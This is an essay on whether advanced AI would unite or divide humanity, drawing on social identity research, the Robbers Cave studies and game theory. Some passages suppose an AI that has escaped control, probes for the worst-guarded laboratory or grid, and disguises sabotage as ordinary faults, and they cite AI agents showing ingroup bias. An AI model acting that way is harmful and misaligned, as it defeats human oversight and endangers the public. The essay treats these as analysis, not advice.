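# Advanced AI and Human Collective Identity: Whether Machines Would Unite or Divide Humanity, and What Could Bind It as a Group

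## What a collective identity is and how AI could affect it

Collective identity is people's sense that they belong to a group, that the membership matters to them, and that the group's fortunes are partly their own. Nations, religions and social classes are common examples. Some people feel a similar attachment to humanity as a whole, though usually more weakly. Social psychologists have studied these attachments since the middle of the twentieth century, mostly to understand prejudice, and their work explains much about when people favour their own group and when two groups can merge into one.

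Artificial intelligence (AI) introduces machines that talk, reason and do jobs that only people used to do, which this research did not have to consider. These machines might draw humans together by giving them something to contrast themselves with. They might instead make people need their groups less, strengthen some groups against others, or become something humans quarrel about. These outcomes are compatible, since they could occur in different places or at different times.

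### Four meanings of "humanity"

Claims about what AI will do to humanity tend to conflate categories, identities, shared interests and group agents. Humanity is a category that includes every human being, whether or not they care about it. It is an identity only to the extent that people feel they belong to it. A shared interest is an outcome that would be better for every member of a group, whether or not the members know it or act on it. A group agent is a group organised to make decisions and act on them as one body.

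The people who pack boxes in a city's warehouses form a category because they do the same work. Many of them may be students who see packing as something to get through until they find a proper job, so the category exists without a collective identity. Even if the packers came to feel proud of the work and loyal to one another, they could still lack a shared interest in the dispute that concerns them most. If the only money for a night-shift raise comes out of the day shift's pay, no settlement is better for everybody. They would all gain from safer conveyor belts, but nothing happens if each packer leaves the complaining to somebody else. A trade union can act for them. It has votes and officers and can sign an agreement or call a strike, which makes it a group agent.

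The four need not arrive in that order. The packers had an interest in safe belts before any of them felt like packers, and a union can go on bargaining for members who pay their dues but feel little attachment to it. Humanity is already a category, its shared identity is patchy, and some of its shared interests look fairly clear, such as not dying out. No body decides for everyone, and theories of group agency address what it would take to create one. So even if AI made people identify more strongly as human, they might still be unable to act together, and a common danger would not by itself make them feel like one people.

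### How little it takes to make a group

Until the 1970s, the leading explanation of hostility between groups was that they wanted the same scarce things. Muzafer Sherif, its best-known advocate, had divided boys at holiday camps into opposing teams for contests that only one team could win, and friendships between boys on different teams broke up. Henri Tajfel and his colleagues wanted to know how many of these conditions they could remove before people stopped favouring their own group.

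Their answer came from minimal-group experiments, which Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas describe in *Minimal Group Effect*. Participants aged 14 and 15 guessed how many dots were on a screen, or said whether they preferred paintings by Klee or by Kandinsky. The experimenters then told each of them privately which group they were in, supposedly based on their answers but in fact at random. Next, each participant divided money between pairs of other participants, identified only by code number and group, so nobody knew who else was in which group. Participants could not award money to themselves.

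Participants gave more to their ingroup, the people they counted as "us", than to the outgroup, the people they counted as "them". Fairness also influenced them, but when they had to choose between a larger sum for the ingroup and a larger lead over the outgroup, they tended to choose the lead. For example, to use invented figures, some would rather their own side got 10 and the other side 6 than their own side got 14 and the other 15. Tajfel and Turner (1979) add in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* that the result held even when the experimenters openly told participants that the groups had been drawn at random.

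Their explanation is social identity theory. People want to think well of themselves, and part of their self-image comes from the groups they belong to. They judge those groups by comparing them with others, so they try to make their own come out ahead. In the laboratory, participants used money for this because it was the only thing on which one group could beat another. Tajfel and Turner expect people to favor their own group in this way only when they see the membership as part of who they are, not just as a label others give them, and see the other group as worth comparing themselves with. Humans and machines therefore do not become "us" and "them" merely because humans share a species and machines exist.

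Critics objected that the participants were only doing what they thought the experimenters wanted. Tajfel replied that this doesn't explain why participants took a bare hint about groups as a cue to compete, when it could just as well have suggested an even split or a joint effort to get as much money as possible out of the experimenters. That seems right, though it leaves open whether people learn this readiness to compete from a particular culture. Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025), in *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, have the best evidence on that point. They put 1,850 people into arbitrary teams and had them choose repeatedly between keeping more for themselves and giving up a little so that another player got much more. The odds of the generous choice were about four and a half times as high when the other player was a teammate, and favouritism appeared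 in every country, though its size varied a lot. Participants had first competed against someone from the other team for a bonus, so these groups were a little more than minimal. The more generous people also discriminated more, which casts doubt on the hope that kindness will solve the problem.

### Threat

People can want their group to come out ahead without hating other groups. Psychologists often explain hostility between groups with intergroup threat theory, which distinguishes two kinds of threat that a group may perceive, rightly or wrongly. Realistic threats are to the group's jobs, resources, power or safety, while symbolic threats are to its values, its way of life or its sense of what makes it special.

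Makashvili, Vardanashvili and Javakhishvili (2018), in *Testing Intergroup Threat Theory*, tested both kinds of threat on students in Tbilisi, Georgia. Each student read a newspaper-style article about the Abirians, a fictional people. In one version, the United Nations planned to settle Abirians in Georgia, where they would compete for jobs and university places, push up taxes and perhaps spread hepatitis C. Another version described the same plan but emphasized their mixture of religions and their support for same-sex marriage. A neutral version gave some history. The students then rated how willing they would be to have an Abirian as a spouse, a boss or their child's teacher, on a scale where 5 meant the firmest refusal. The averages were 3.39 after the realistic threat, 3.47 after the symbolic one and 2.82 after the neutral article. The two threats therefore had about the same effect.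 However, the neutral article also left out the settlement plan, so part of the gap may come from the prospect of any newcomers.

It is easy to imagine AI in the place of the Abirians, whom one article described as able to "easily compete with the local population" for work. *Did Artificial Intelligence Invade Humans?*, a study of patients' attitudes to medical AI, looks at AI in much the same way. Its questionnaire covers the fear that AI will take doctors' jobs, which is a realistic threat, and the fear that AI will miss what is unique about a patient's condition, which the study classes as a symbolic threat to the individual. A machine that outperforms people at mathematics or music could also be a symbolic threat to humans generally, even if nobody lost any income.

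### Making the group larger

The common ingroup identity model of Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio holds that hostility between groups falls when their members come to see themselves as one larger group. In this model, people still favour their own group, but that group now includes people they used to see as outsiders.

*Recategorization and Prosocial Behavior*, by Dovidio, Gaertner and colleagues, describes an experiment in which participants worked in two groups, "overestimators" and "underestimators". The researchers then either kept the groups separate or got them to think of themselves as one. Each participant later heard a recording of a woman who had fallen ill and needed help putting up posters. When the groups stayed separate, participants agreed to put up an average of 4.83 posters for a woman from their own group and 2.25 for one from the other. When the groups merged, the averages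 were 3.08 and 3.92. Merging the groups removed the bias but did not increase the average amount of help, which was about three and a half posters in both conditions.

The effect also appeared outside the laboratory, at a football match between two universities. Black interviewers wearing a hat from one of the universities asked White fans for an interview. When the hat was from the fan's own university, 59 percent agreed, compared with 36 percent when it was from the rival. The match contributed to this by making the universities more salient, or more present in people's minds, so the same hats might have had no effect in a supermarket.

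People don't always want to give up their smaller group, since it may be where they get their friends, help and standing. The model therefore allows for a dual identity, in which someone identifies with both the smaller group and the larger group that contains it. Dovidio and Gaertner found that in the United States minorities tend to prefer this arrangement, while majorities prefer a single common identity. White students at Colgate University watched a video of a Black student who described himself as a Colgate student, a Black person, a Black Colgate student or a unique individual. They showed the least prejudice towards Black people in general, and volunteered the most time to a Black student organisation, when he called himself simply a Colgate student. Prejudice was no lower when he called himself a Black Colgate student than when he called himself a Black person. A human identity that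 leaves room for nations and faiths faces a similar risk, that the people with the most power in the larger group will take a dual identity as a refusal to join.

A related difficulty is that people tend to picture the larger group in their own image and then judge others less favorably for not fitting it. *Unpacking all-inclusive superordinate categories* (Carmona, Guerra and colleagues, 2022) looked for this tendency in two very broad groups, "humans" and "citizens of the world". Among 168 people from 25 countries, those who identified strongly as humans were more willing to help migrants, while those who identified strongly as citizens of the world were more inclined to oppose helping them. In an experiment that brought one label or the other to mind, willingness to help did not differ. The correlations may therefore reflect who is drawn to each label more than the label's effect on them.

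### Measuring identification with humanity

Identification with humanity, which some studies call panhumanism, means seeing all human beings as one's own group. The usual measure, from *All Humanity Is My Ingroup* (McFarland, Webb and Brown, 2012), has nine questions. People answer each one three times on a five-point scale, for their community, their country, and people all over the world. The questions include how close they feel to each group, how often they call it "we", and how much they want to help its members when they are in need. According to *Perceived parenting and identification with all humanity*, the answers fall into two clusters, a feeling of bond and a feeling of concern. All the questions are verbal. In a separate, pictorial measure of closeness, people choose among pairs of circles that overlap to different degrees.

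According to *AI Experience Predicts Identification with Humankind* (Wang and Peng, 2023), people who score high on identification with humankind worry more about global poverty, care more about human rights, give more support to international charities and show more empathy. They are also less ethnocentric and less drawn to authoritarian politics. These are correlations, and they could arise because warm people give warm answers about everyone, neighbours and strangers abroad alike.

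Researchers separate identification with humanity from identification with smaller groups in two ways. *The role of early intergroup experiences for identification with all humanity* predicts a person's score for humanity from their scores for community and country, then keeps only the difference between the actual and predicted scores. Wang and Peng use a simpler method, subtracting the score for the nation from the score for humanity. If one person gives their nation 5 and humanity 4, and another gives them 2 and 3, the second person scores higher (+1 against −1) despite feeling less for humanity. On this measure, identification with humanity can rise because people feel less attached to their nation, even if they feel no closer to humanity.

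The attachment is also found outside rich Western countries. *Beyond WEIRD societies* (Hamer, Penczek and colleagues, 2026) compared 45 countries and found fairly small differences between them, with the highest scores in India, South Africa and Ghana. Scores tended to be higher in countries with a lower quality of life and in less globalised countries.

### Four roles for AI

These effects don't require superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. In late 2026, more than a billion people use AI. The strongest systems finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. They also act as agents that browse the web, send email and buy things for users. With these abilities and this many users, AI can already play at least four roles in human groups.

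AI could be an outside group, the "them" that turns all humans into "us". Wang and Peng argue that an outgroup has to be both similar and close to the ingroup, because people measure themselves only against rivals of the same kind. Football fans, for example, compare their team with another university's football team, never with its baseball team. In Wang and Peng's Chinese samples, people with more experience of AI saw it as more humanlike and nearer to human ability, and also identified more with humankind relative to China. This is a correlation, and it depends on a score that subtracts identification with China from identification with humankind. Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020) took up the same idea with robot workers in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* Social identity theory does not guarantee that AI would unite people, though. Tajfel and Turner noted that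 the losers of a contest they regard as fair sometimes come to admire the winners, so people whom AI outperforms may just defer to it.

AI could also strengthen groups that already exist. If a government, party or church gained power from strong AI, its rivals would feel a realistic threat from other humans rather than from the machine. Wang and Peng are hopeful because they expect AI to make resources less scarce, which would give groups less to fight over. The minimal-group results count against this. If people will give up absolute gains to stay ahead of an arbitrary outgroup, abundance will not end the rivalry, particularly when one side owns the AI that produces it.

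AI could also substitute for what groups provide. People go to a congregation, a union or an extended family partly for advice, company and help in trouble, and an AI system can supply some of that at any hour. A packer who gets good answers about their employment contract from a chatbot has one less reason to go to the union meeting. Packers would still be a category with a shared interest, but their collective identity may fade, and the union with it. Nothing in this process pushes people to identify with humanity as a whole instead, so they may just belong to fewer groups.

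Finally, people could begin to count AI as one of "us". *Beyond Overlap* introduces a scale for how far people include AI in their sense of self. Among people who included it to a high degree, stronger identification with AI went along with feeling less threatened by it. Among those who hardly included it, stronger identification went along with feeling more threatened. Accepting AI into the group may harm its human members. A study led by Hye-young Kim at the London School of Economics, described in LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse*, found that contact with humanlike AI can lead people to treat real humans with less care. AI agents can also share the human tendency to favour one's own group. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) divided 64 AI agents into two arbitrary groups and had them share out points. The agents favoured their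 own group, but stopped when the researchers told them that the other group was human.

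## The case that AI would unite humans as one group

In the most hopeful of these four roles, AI is the outside group that makes all humans see themselves as "us". People who expect this usually rely on one of two arguments, and they often fail to distinguish them. The contrast argument is that human differences look small beside a machine. The common-danger argument is that people who face the same threat pull together. Either could hold without the other. A robot that carries plates in a restaurant may remind the diners of what they have in common, even though it endangers nobody. An asteroid heading for Earth would be a common danger, but people wouldn't compare themselves with it.

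### The contrast argument

Jackson and colleagues argue that people from different groups share traits that robots lack. They note that Christians and Muslims believe different things but are both flesh and blood, and that "Latinos and Asians may eat different foods, but at least they eat." They expect race and religion to seem less important as robots take over more work and become more salient.

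The reasoning comes from self-categorization theory, which the psychologist John Turner and his colleagues developed out of social identity theory in the 1980s. Hornsey (2008) explains in *Social Identity Theory and Self-categorization Theory* that people can think of themselves as individuals, as members of a particular human group, or as human beings. When one of these levels becomes more salient, the others become less so. If a robot prompts someone to think "I am human," that person should therefore, for the moment, think less about being Catholic or Korean.

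The level at which people identify as a group depends on who else is around. Salzarulo (2006), in *A Continuous Opinion Dynamics Model Based on the Principle of Meta-Contrast*, gives the example of two French speakers who would feel they had little in common if they passed each other in Paris, but would feel very close in a small village in the Amazon. This illustrates the meta-contrast principle, which holds that people tend to see a set of individuals as a group when its members differ more from outsiders than from one another. The meta-contrast ratio is the average difference between members and outsiders, divided by the average difference among members.

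Suppose an observer places people on a line according to how they live, so that people with similar habits are close together. Group A has members at 1 and 5, and group B has members at 3 and 7. The groups overlap so much that B's member at 3 is closer to each member of A than they are to each other. With nobody else in view, A scores only 0.75, because its members are an average of 3 from the members of B and 4 from each other. "Human" has no score because there are no outsiders.

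If we add machines at 20 and 22, the four humans differ from the machines by 17 on average and from one another by 3.33, so "human" scores 17 ÷ 3.33, or 5.1. A's score also rises, because the machines are outsiders to A too, but only to 10.5 ÷ 4, or 2.6. "Human" therefore fits better than A, as the contrast argument predicts.

The result changes if the groups are compact and far apart. If A is at 1 and 2, B at 5 and 6, and the machines at 20 and 21, "human" scores 17 ÷ 3, or 5.7, which is higher than before. But A scores 11.5 ÷ 1, or 11.5, so the narrow group remains the stronger category.

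| Positions on the line | "Human" | "A" | "B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (1, 5), B (3, 7), no machines | none | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| A (1, 5), B (3, 7), machines at 20 and 22 | 5.1 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| A (1, 2), B (5, 6), no machines | none | 4 | 4 |
| A (1, 2), B (5, 6), machines at 20 and 21 | 5.7 | 11.5 | 9.5 |

In the second case, the arrival of the machines nearly triples A's score. Making the machines more different from people would not put "human" ahead either. If they stood at 200 and 201, "human" would score about 66 and A about 102. The contrast argument therefore works only if the human groups overlap or at least lie close together. With the machines back at their original positions, A at 1 and 2, and B at 3 and 4, "human" just wins, by 10.8 to 10.5. Supporters of two football clubs in the same city probably overlap on almost everything except the club. Two peoples who have different languages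 and schools and rarely intermarry are closer to the second case, and that is the kind of division people would most like AI to heal.

Machines could also come too close to humans to unite them. If the machines in the first case stood at 6 and 8, "human" would score just under 1, because the humans would differ from one another slightly more than from the machines. On lines such as fluency or skill at work, AI has been moving towards humans and has passed them in places. Machines may stay far away on some other line, such as having a body, but people would have to care about that line. Wang and Peng, however, hold that an outgroup must be similar and close to the ingroup, so a machine that unites people would need to be near enough to invite comparison and far enough away to make humans look alike.

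Even when people see themselves as one human group, some may seem more human than others. In self-categorization theory, the most typical member of a group is close to the other members and far from outsiders. In the first case, the people at 3 and 5 are equally close to the other humans, but the one at 3 is further from the machines and so counts as more typical. The person at 7, nearest the machines, is the least typical of the four. If warmth came to distinguish humans from machines, reserved and calculating people could end up at the edge of the group.

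The ratio also covers only part of what makes a category salient. According to Hornsey, people have to behave as others expect members of the category to behave, and the category has to come readily to mind, either because something has just brought it up or because people use it often. Nationality comes up whenever people show a passport, vote or watch an international match. Fewer occasions remind people that they are human, though daily dealings with machines might add more. The French speakers in the Amazon presumably stop thinking of each other as a group once they are home in Paris.

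### The common-danger argument

In a speech to the United Nations General Assembly in September 1987, US President Ronald Reagan argued that a common danger would unite humanity, reflecting on "how quickly our differences worldwide would vanish if we were facing an alien threat" (Reagan Library, 1987). The legal theorist Carl Schmitt had argued that humanity as a whole has no enemy, at least on this planet, and Reagan's imagined enemy came from outside it. But Reagan immediately went on to ask whether an alien force was not already here, in the form of war and the threat of war.

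That second remark weakens the first. By 1987, nuclear war had threatened Americans and Soviets alike for decades, and their differences had not vanished. In the same speech, Reagan told the Soviet Union to leave Afghanistan and said that the two countries would probably always have differences. He also announced that they had agreed in principle to eliminate a class of nuclear weapons. The shared danger had probably helped them reach that deal, but they were still rivals. Such cooperation might satisfy people who mainly want to survive, but people who hope for a common human identity would want more.

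Social scientists call the general idea the common-enemy effect. De Jaegher (2021), in *Common‐Enemy Effects*, defines it as an increase in cooperation that comes from dealing with a common enemy, which can be a person, a group or nature. Examples are easy to find, which may be why people readily believe in the effect. Stein (1976), in *Conflict and Cohesion*, reviewed the studies of whether outside conflict makes a group more cohesive and concluded that the claim is "not uniformly true" and depends on other variables.

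### What restored peace at Robbers Cave

The best-known experiment on reconciling hostile groups is one of Sherif's holiday-camp studies, held at Robbers Cave in Oklahoma in 1954. The boys were 11 or 12 years old, did well at school, came from similar Protestant families and had never met. They formed two groups, the Eagles and the Rattlers, and the researchers then set the groups against each other in a tournament with attractive prizes. Soon the boys were trading insults and raiding each other's cabins. The two groups' backgrounds overlapped almost completely, but the boys still found differences to dislike once they had something to compete for, so overlap does not guarantee peace.

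Sherif's *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict* reports that the researchers first brought the two groups of boys together for meals and films. The boys used these occasions to abuse each other, sometimes physically. The researchers then set up problems that neither group could solve alone. The camp's water ran short, the boys wanted a film that neither group could get without the other, and the only vehicle that could fetch food broke down when everyone was hungry.

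The hostility faded gradually over a series of problems. By the end, 23 percent of one group's choices of friends, up from almost none, and 36 percent of the other's were boys from the opposing group. The share of the harshest judgments, such as "all of them are stinkers", fell from 21 to 1.5 percent in one group and from 36.5 to 6 percent in the other. Most friendships were still within the boys' own groups, so the experiment produced two groups that got on and, to some extent, formed a larger group.

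Sherif also knew that a common enemy could unite groups, because he had used one effectively in 1949. He left it out in 1954 because uniting some groups against others leads to bigger and more destructive conflicts in the long run. Even so, according to Age of the Sage, the camp staff blamed the water shortage on "vandals", which gave the boys someone to be angry with while they searched the pipes. PsyBlog reports that in a study between those two, the boys ganged up on the experimenters. This is a discouraging precedent for anyone who hopes that a danger some people have created will unite everybody else without turning them against its creators.

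An AI that its makers wanted would be a superordinate goal only if it gave rival groups a series of problems to solve together. A single frightening announcement would be more like the first film night in the Robbers Cave experiment, which the two groups of boys attended together without becoming less hostile.

### A common foe for Washington and Beijing

The *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman applied the common-danger argument to AI in May 2026, shortly before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet in Beijing. His column *The U.S. and China Have a Common Foe* (2026) compares the occasion with Richard Nixon's 1972 meeting with Mao Zedong, which brought the two countries into a tacit alliance against the Soviet Union. Friedman quotes Craig Mundie, a former head of research and strategy at Microsoft, on the new shared problem: "It is not another country; it's a technology".

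The United States and China have long planted malicious software in each other's systems, but each knew that if it turned off the other's lights, the other could do the same. Friedman warns that AI agents that can find and exploit software flaws could give a terrorist or criminal group similar power at very little cost. He pictures two men in a cave with a laptop and a satellite connection attacking any society's infrastructure. He wants the American and Chinese governments to work out safeguards with seven leading AI companies from both countries.

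The enemy in Friedman's column is therefore mostly other humans who have AI, such as the men in the cave. This makes the column a good argument for cooperation between two powerful states but a weaker one for a united humanity. The comparison with 1972 has the same limit, because Nixon and Mao came together against a third country. Friedman's earlier column, *The one danger that should unite the US and China*, predicted that AI would make the two countries compete for dominance and cooperate with equal energy, which sounds more like Reagan's arms deal than like the end of differences.

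A reply in China's state-run Global Times shows how easily a common enemy can become a particular group of people. It accepts that AI in the hands of extremists and criminals threatens both China and the United States, and that all of humanity must face the problem. But it also calls "Taiwan independence" a common enemy and urges Washington to oppose it.

### Why an intelligent enemy might help

One version of the common-danger argument does not rely on anyone's feelings. De Jaegher and Hoyer (2012), in *Cooperation and the common enemy effect*, imagine two defenders who share something valuable and will both lose it if an attack hits a defender who has taken no precautions. For example, it might be worth 15 to each defender, while precautions reduce a defender's payoff by 10.

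If the blow comes from nature, it falls on one of the two defenders at random. If both take precautions, each ends up with 15 − 10 = 5. If only one does, the blow has an even chance of landing on the protected side, so the unprotected defender expects 7.5 and the protected one expects 7.5 − 10 = −2.5. If neither does, both get 0. Each defender therefore does better without precautions, whatever the other does, and both end up with 0 when they could have had 5. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

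If the blow comes instead from an intelligent attacker who looks for the weak point, a careless defender with a careful partner now gets 0, because the attacker is sure to strike the unprotected side. Taking precautions would have brought 5. Cooperation becomes stable, provided each defender trusts the other to do their part, since a careful defender with a careless partner loses 10 for nothing. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

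This part of the common-danger argument applies to AI but not to floods or asteroids. A superintelligence that had escaped control and was looking for the worst-guarded laboratory or power grid would make every country's safety depend on the most careless one. Rivals would then have a reason to help each other even if they felt no kinship. However, De Jaegher and Hoyer also show that the attacker does better if it can commit to striking at random, because the defenders then become careless again. A hostile AI system might do best by making its sabotage look like a run of ordinary faults.

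The stag hunt also depends on both sides seeing the machine as the attacker, and at present each probably sees the other that way. Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* (2026) describes military AI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries would be safer with restraint but each speeds up because it fears falling victim to the other. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), think the stag hunt is the better model for global AI competition. But part of their "stag" is avoiding mistakes such as escalating because one side overestimates the threat from the other. Even in their more hopeful account, much of the danger is what humans might do to each other with AI.

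### A threat that some humans own

A danger can unite people only if they notice it, it threatens all of them, and they don't blame one another for it. In the Robbers Cave experiment, the boys noticed the water shortage because they were thirsty, and it affected both groups equally. An AI that some people build and own may meet none of these conditions.

People would not recognize much of the harm from AI as AI's doing. When a hospital's computers go down, the staff see a computer failure, and a clerk whose job disappears gets a letter from a manager. People notice the damage in both cases, but the damage itself gives them no reason to see a machine as their common enemy.

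The harm is also uneven. Software that replaces a firm's translators is a realistic threat to the translators but saves the firm's owners money. Jackson and colleagues describe a prediction that rivals their own, that automation will make jobs scarcer and so increase hostility between the groups competing for them, especially towards immigrants. They note that the Industrial Revolution amplified ethnic and class hostility in Europe and the United States. But they also cite the observation that people tend to fear immigrants or robots but seldom both. Barack Obama often warned about automation and never about immigration, while Donald Trump, at the time they wrote, had done the reverse. This might mean that fear of machines can replace fear of foreigners, but I think it more likely shows that two politicians with different supporters chose different things to blame, which is hardly a sign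 of unity.

Blame is the hardest problem, because an AI system has a maker, an owner and usually a home country. If an American system crippled Chinese ports, people in China would have an obvious American culprit to blame instead of machines in general. Warnings about a common foe can also look suspicious. In De Jaegher and Hoyer's model, even a well-meaning government may avoid telling its people whether they face a natural threat or an enemy, because the possibility of an enemy keeps them cooperating. Citizens who suspect this have reason to discount such a warning, as do rivals who think it is a trick to slow them down.

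Loss of control is the best answer to these objections. If an AI system acted against its makers' wishes and they could not stop it, owning it would not protect them. Nonzero makes the same point about national borders, arguing that a lethal contagious pathogen would probably reach the United States whichever country's AI helped create it, and that rogue AI agents could threaten Americans wherever they came from. The Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* therefore bases its case for cooperation on self-interest.

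This answer works well on whether the danger is shared. It works less well on blame, because the owners would be victims but would also have built the AI, and everyone else would remember that. It works even less well on visibility. Before control is lost, most people have only experts' warnings to go on, and afterwards there may be no time for the long series of joint tasks that reconciled the Eagles and the Rattlers. Unity would be most likely after a string of smaller failures that clearly came from the machines themselves, hit several countries at once, and were bad enough to require joint repairs but left people able to make them.

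## The case that AI would weaken national, religious and class identities

AI could weaken group identities even if nobody feared it. On one long-standing view, people identify strongly with nations, classes and religions partly because somebody needs them to. States have needed soldiers and taxpayers, workers have needed each other in disputes with employers, and believers have needed people who know the scriptures and can advise them in trouble. If AI met these needs, there would be less reason to maintain the groups, and attachment to them might fade.

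This reasoning explains how an identity arose. To predict its decline, we must also assume that the identity depends on continual upkeep by teachers, union officials or clergy, and that they will stop providing it once the need has gone. Most of the objections concern these assumptions.

### Nations that no longer need their citizens

Ernest Gellner argued in *Nations and Nationalism* (1983) that industrial economies created the need for nations. Peasants could spend their lives among people who spoke the same dialect, so it hardly mattered if the emperor spoke another language. Industrial workers change jobs, follow written instructions and deal with strangers, so they need a standard language and a general education. Only a state could afford to school everyone, and it usually did so in one language. People's prospects then depended on whether that language was their own. A Czech speaker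 looking for office work in a German-speaking administration had a practical reason to want a Czech state.

Gellner died in 1995, so applying his theory to today's AI is an inference. Machine translation would let the Czech speaker work in the German office without learning German. If AI did the office work itself, the economy would no longer need millions of people with the same schooling. Parents could then choose AI tutors that taught in any language and tradition, and children on the same street might grow up knowing different national heroes or none. However, critics of Gellner have long pointed out that the Greeks rose against Ottoman rule in 1821, when they had almost no industry. If nations can form without an industrial economy, they may also survive without one.

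The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that rulers who wanted large armies had to get men and money from their populations, give something in return, and make people care about the country they were fighting for. Eugen Weber's *Peasants into Frenchmen* (1976) describes villagers in late nineteenth-century France who spoke little French and had only a vague idea of France until schools, roads and military service reached them.

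In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply Tilly's argument to AI. They hold that mass education and broad political rights arose partly because states depended on their citizens, and that AI could end this dependence. If AI did most of the work, governments would be funded by taxes on AI profits instead of wages. With automated police and armies, they would no longer rely on people who can refuse an order or stand aside during a coup. The nearest existing examples are rentier states, which are funded by oil or similar income and tend to be less responsive to citizens whom they hardly tax. A government could share AI profits with people who had lost their jobs, but those people would then depend on a state that no longer needed them.

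This is a prediction about power, and the claim that people would also feel less attached to their nation is an inference from it. The inference is plausible, since a government that needs neither recruits nor taxpayers has less reason to pay for national history lessons and veterans' parades. But it depends on the same assumptions as the original scenario. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption has held up well so far, but the political consequences are much less certain than the technical progress.

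Rentier states provide evidence against the inference that living on AI income would weaken national identity. The United Arab Emirates has no personal income tax, yet it introduced compulsory military service for male citizens in 2014, and its government seems to have wanted to build national feeling as well as recruit soldiers. In Kuwait, citizenship brings so many benefits that people have argued bitterly over who counts as Kuwaiti. If people lived on a share of their country's AI income, their citizenship might be worth more than anything they owned, and they would have good reason to care who else got it.

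A nation could also lose importance while its members love it as much as ever. Kulveit and colleagues mention the Indigenous peoples of North America, whose art and links between tribes have in some ways grown stronger even though these peoples remain marginal within modern states. A country whose government ran mostly on AI might likewise keep its festivals, songs and football team.

### Class without wages

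Karl Marx expected factory workers to become a self-conscious class because they shared a situation and an opponent. They all had to work for wages, and they could hurt their employers by striking. The warehouse packers' union has power only as long as nobody else can pack the boxes. Kulveit and colleagues note that workers' pay has stayed at around 60 percent of US output for over a century, and they expect unions to lose leverage once AI can replace their members. They also describe a scenario in which wages rise in the early stages of automation and collapse before it is complete. In that case, workers might see little need to organise until strikes had stopped working.

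The further claim, that people with no labour to sell would stop thinking of themselves as workers, is again an inference from older theory. The best historical test is a small study from the early 1930s, in which Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel examined Marienthal, an Austrian village whose factory had closed. The villagers had more free time than before, yet they borrowed fewer library books and took less part in politics. Their common life shrank, although losing their jobs together might have drawn them closer. But they were also very poor, and people who lived comfortably on AI profits might keep their clubs and political parties going. A new class conflict could also arise between the owners of AI and everyone else, but it would be based on ownership rather than work.

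### Religion, texts and advice

At the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos in January 2026, the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that AI would take over whatever consists of words, including law, books and the religions founded on books (World Economic Forum, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, 2026, audio; Digital Watch, 2026, transcript). His main example is Judaism, which in his account gives ultimate authority to texts, and to humans only because they have learned those texts. AI can easily remember every word of all the Jewish books, which no human can do. So Harari asks what happens to such a religion "when the greatest expert on the holy book is an AI".

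Computers have held searchable collections of rabbinic rulings since the 1960s, and rabbis kept their authority, but those computers only found passages, and people still had to interpret them. Printing is a better comparison for AI. In the sixteenth century, printed Bibles in everyday languages let many Europeans read scripture for themselves, and the Catholic clergy lost much of its control over its interpretation. Religious identity did not fade as a result, and people formed new churches and fought wars over them.

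Harari seems to expect something similar. He imagines AI systems founding a religion that wins millions of believers, and remarks that almost all earlier religions claimed to come from a non-human intelligence. His argument is about who holds authority, and it doesn't by itself show that religious identity would weaken. A Muslim could regularly ask an AI system about points of Islamic law and feel no less Muslim. Believers may also not trust the system. *Live from Davos 2026*, the Forum's daily record (Markovitz, Letzing and colleagues, 2026), reports that Harari told another panel that the most intelligent entities "can also be the most deluded".

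Religions also offer advice, company and ritual, and AI competes with these to different degrees. In a 2026 Gallup survey of people aged 15 to 22, reported in Pplware's *Amigos reais ou virtuais?*, 68 percent had asked AI for advice about a worry or a decision. People who attend a congregation mainly for guidance could stop going if they get it from AI. Ritual is harder to replace. Orthodox Jewish communal prayer, for example, requires ten men to be present, and an AI system cannot count as one of them.

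### Changing group boundaries by conversation

AI might also affect identities directly, by discussing them with people or by managing how people talk to each other. Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues (2024), in *E-contact facilitated by conversational agents reduces interethnic prejudice and anxiety in Afghanistan*, tested the second method in 2022, under Taliban rule. They put 128 educated, English-speaking Afghans into online groups of four, each with two Pashtuns and either two Tajiks or two Hazaras. The groups spent two hours drafting a proposal about Afghanistan's frozen assets, then three days on a plan for informal settlements. In 24 of the 32 groups, an AI facilitator posted prompts, such as a question about the merits of somebody's idea. It followed fixed rules, did not use a large language model, and was not meant to argue about ethnicity.

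Participants rated the closest relationship they would accept with someone from the other ethnic group, from 1 for marriage to 7 for excluding that person from the country. The average fell from 3.04 to 2.78 in groups with the facilitator and rose from 2.50 to 3.00 in groups without it. Anxiety about meeting the other ethnic group also fell with the facilitator and stayed about the same without it. The participants without a facilitator began with less prejudice, so some of the contrast may come from the two sets of scores drifting towards each other by chance. This is more likely because only eight groups had no facilitator.

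Prejudice fell even though the participants' ethnicity, such as Pashtun or Hazara, appeared beside their names throughout. This suggests that AI could improve relations between groups without weakening anyone's identity. The common ingroup identity model allows for this through dual identity, but this section's functional theories predict a different outcome.

In *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?*, Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst (2026) had 658 white, non-Latino American adults type their views on immigration from Latin America and then discuss them with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for five rounds. Depending on the participant, the chatbot argued that immigrants and other residents were all part of one American group, that immigrants could be both American and Latin American, or that the two groups were separate and hard to reconcile. A control group instead discussed technology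 in everyday life.

Both the common and the dual versions made participants less inclined to see the immigrants as a separate group, by about 0.3 standard deviations, a modest but respectable shift for one short conversation. The dual version also strengthened the view that immigrants are both American and members of their own group. No version made participants more likely to see the immigrants simply as Americans, and the chatbot that argued for separation changed none of these views. The researchers suggest that a single conversation is better at weakening group boundaries than at building them.

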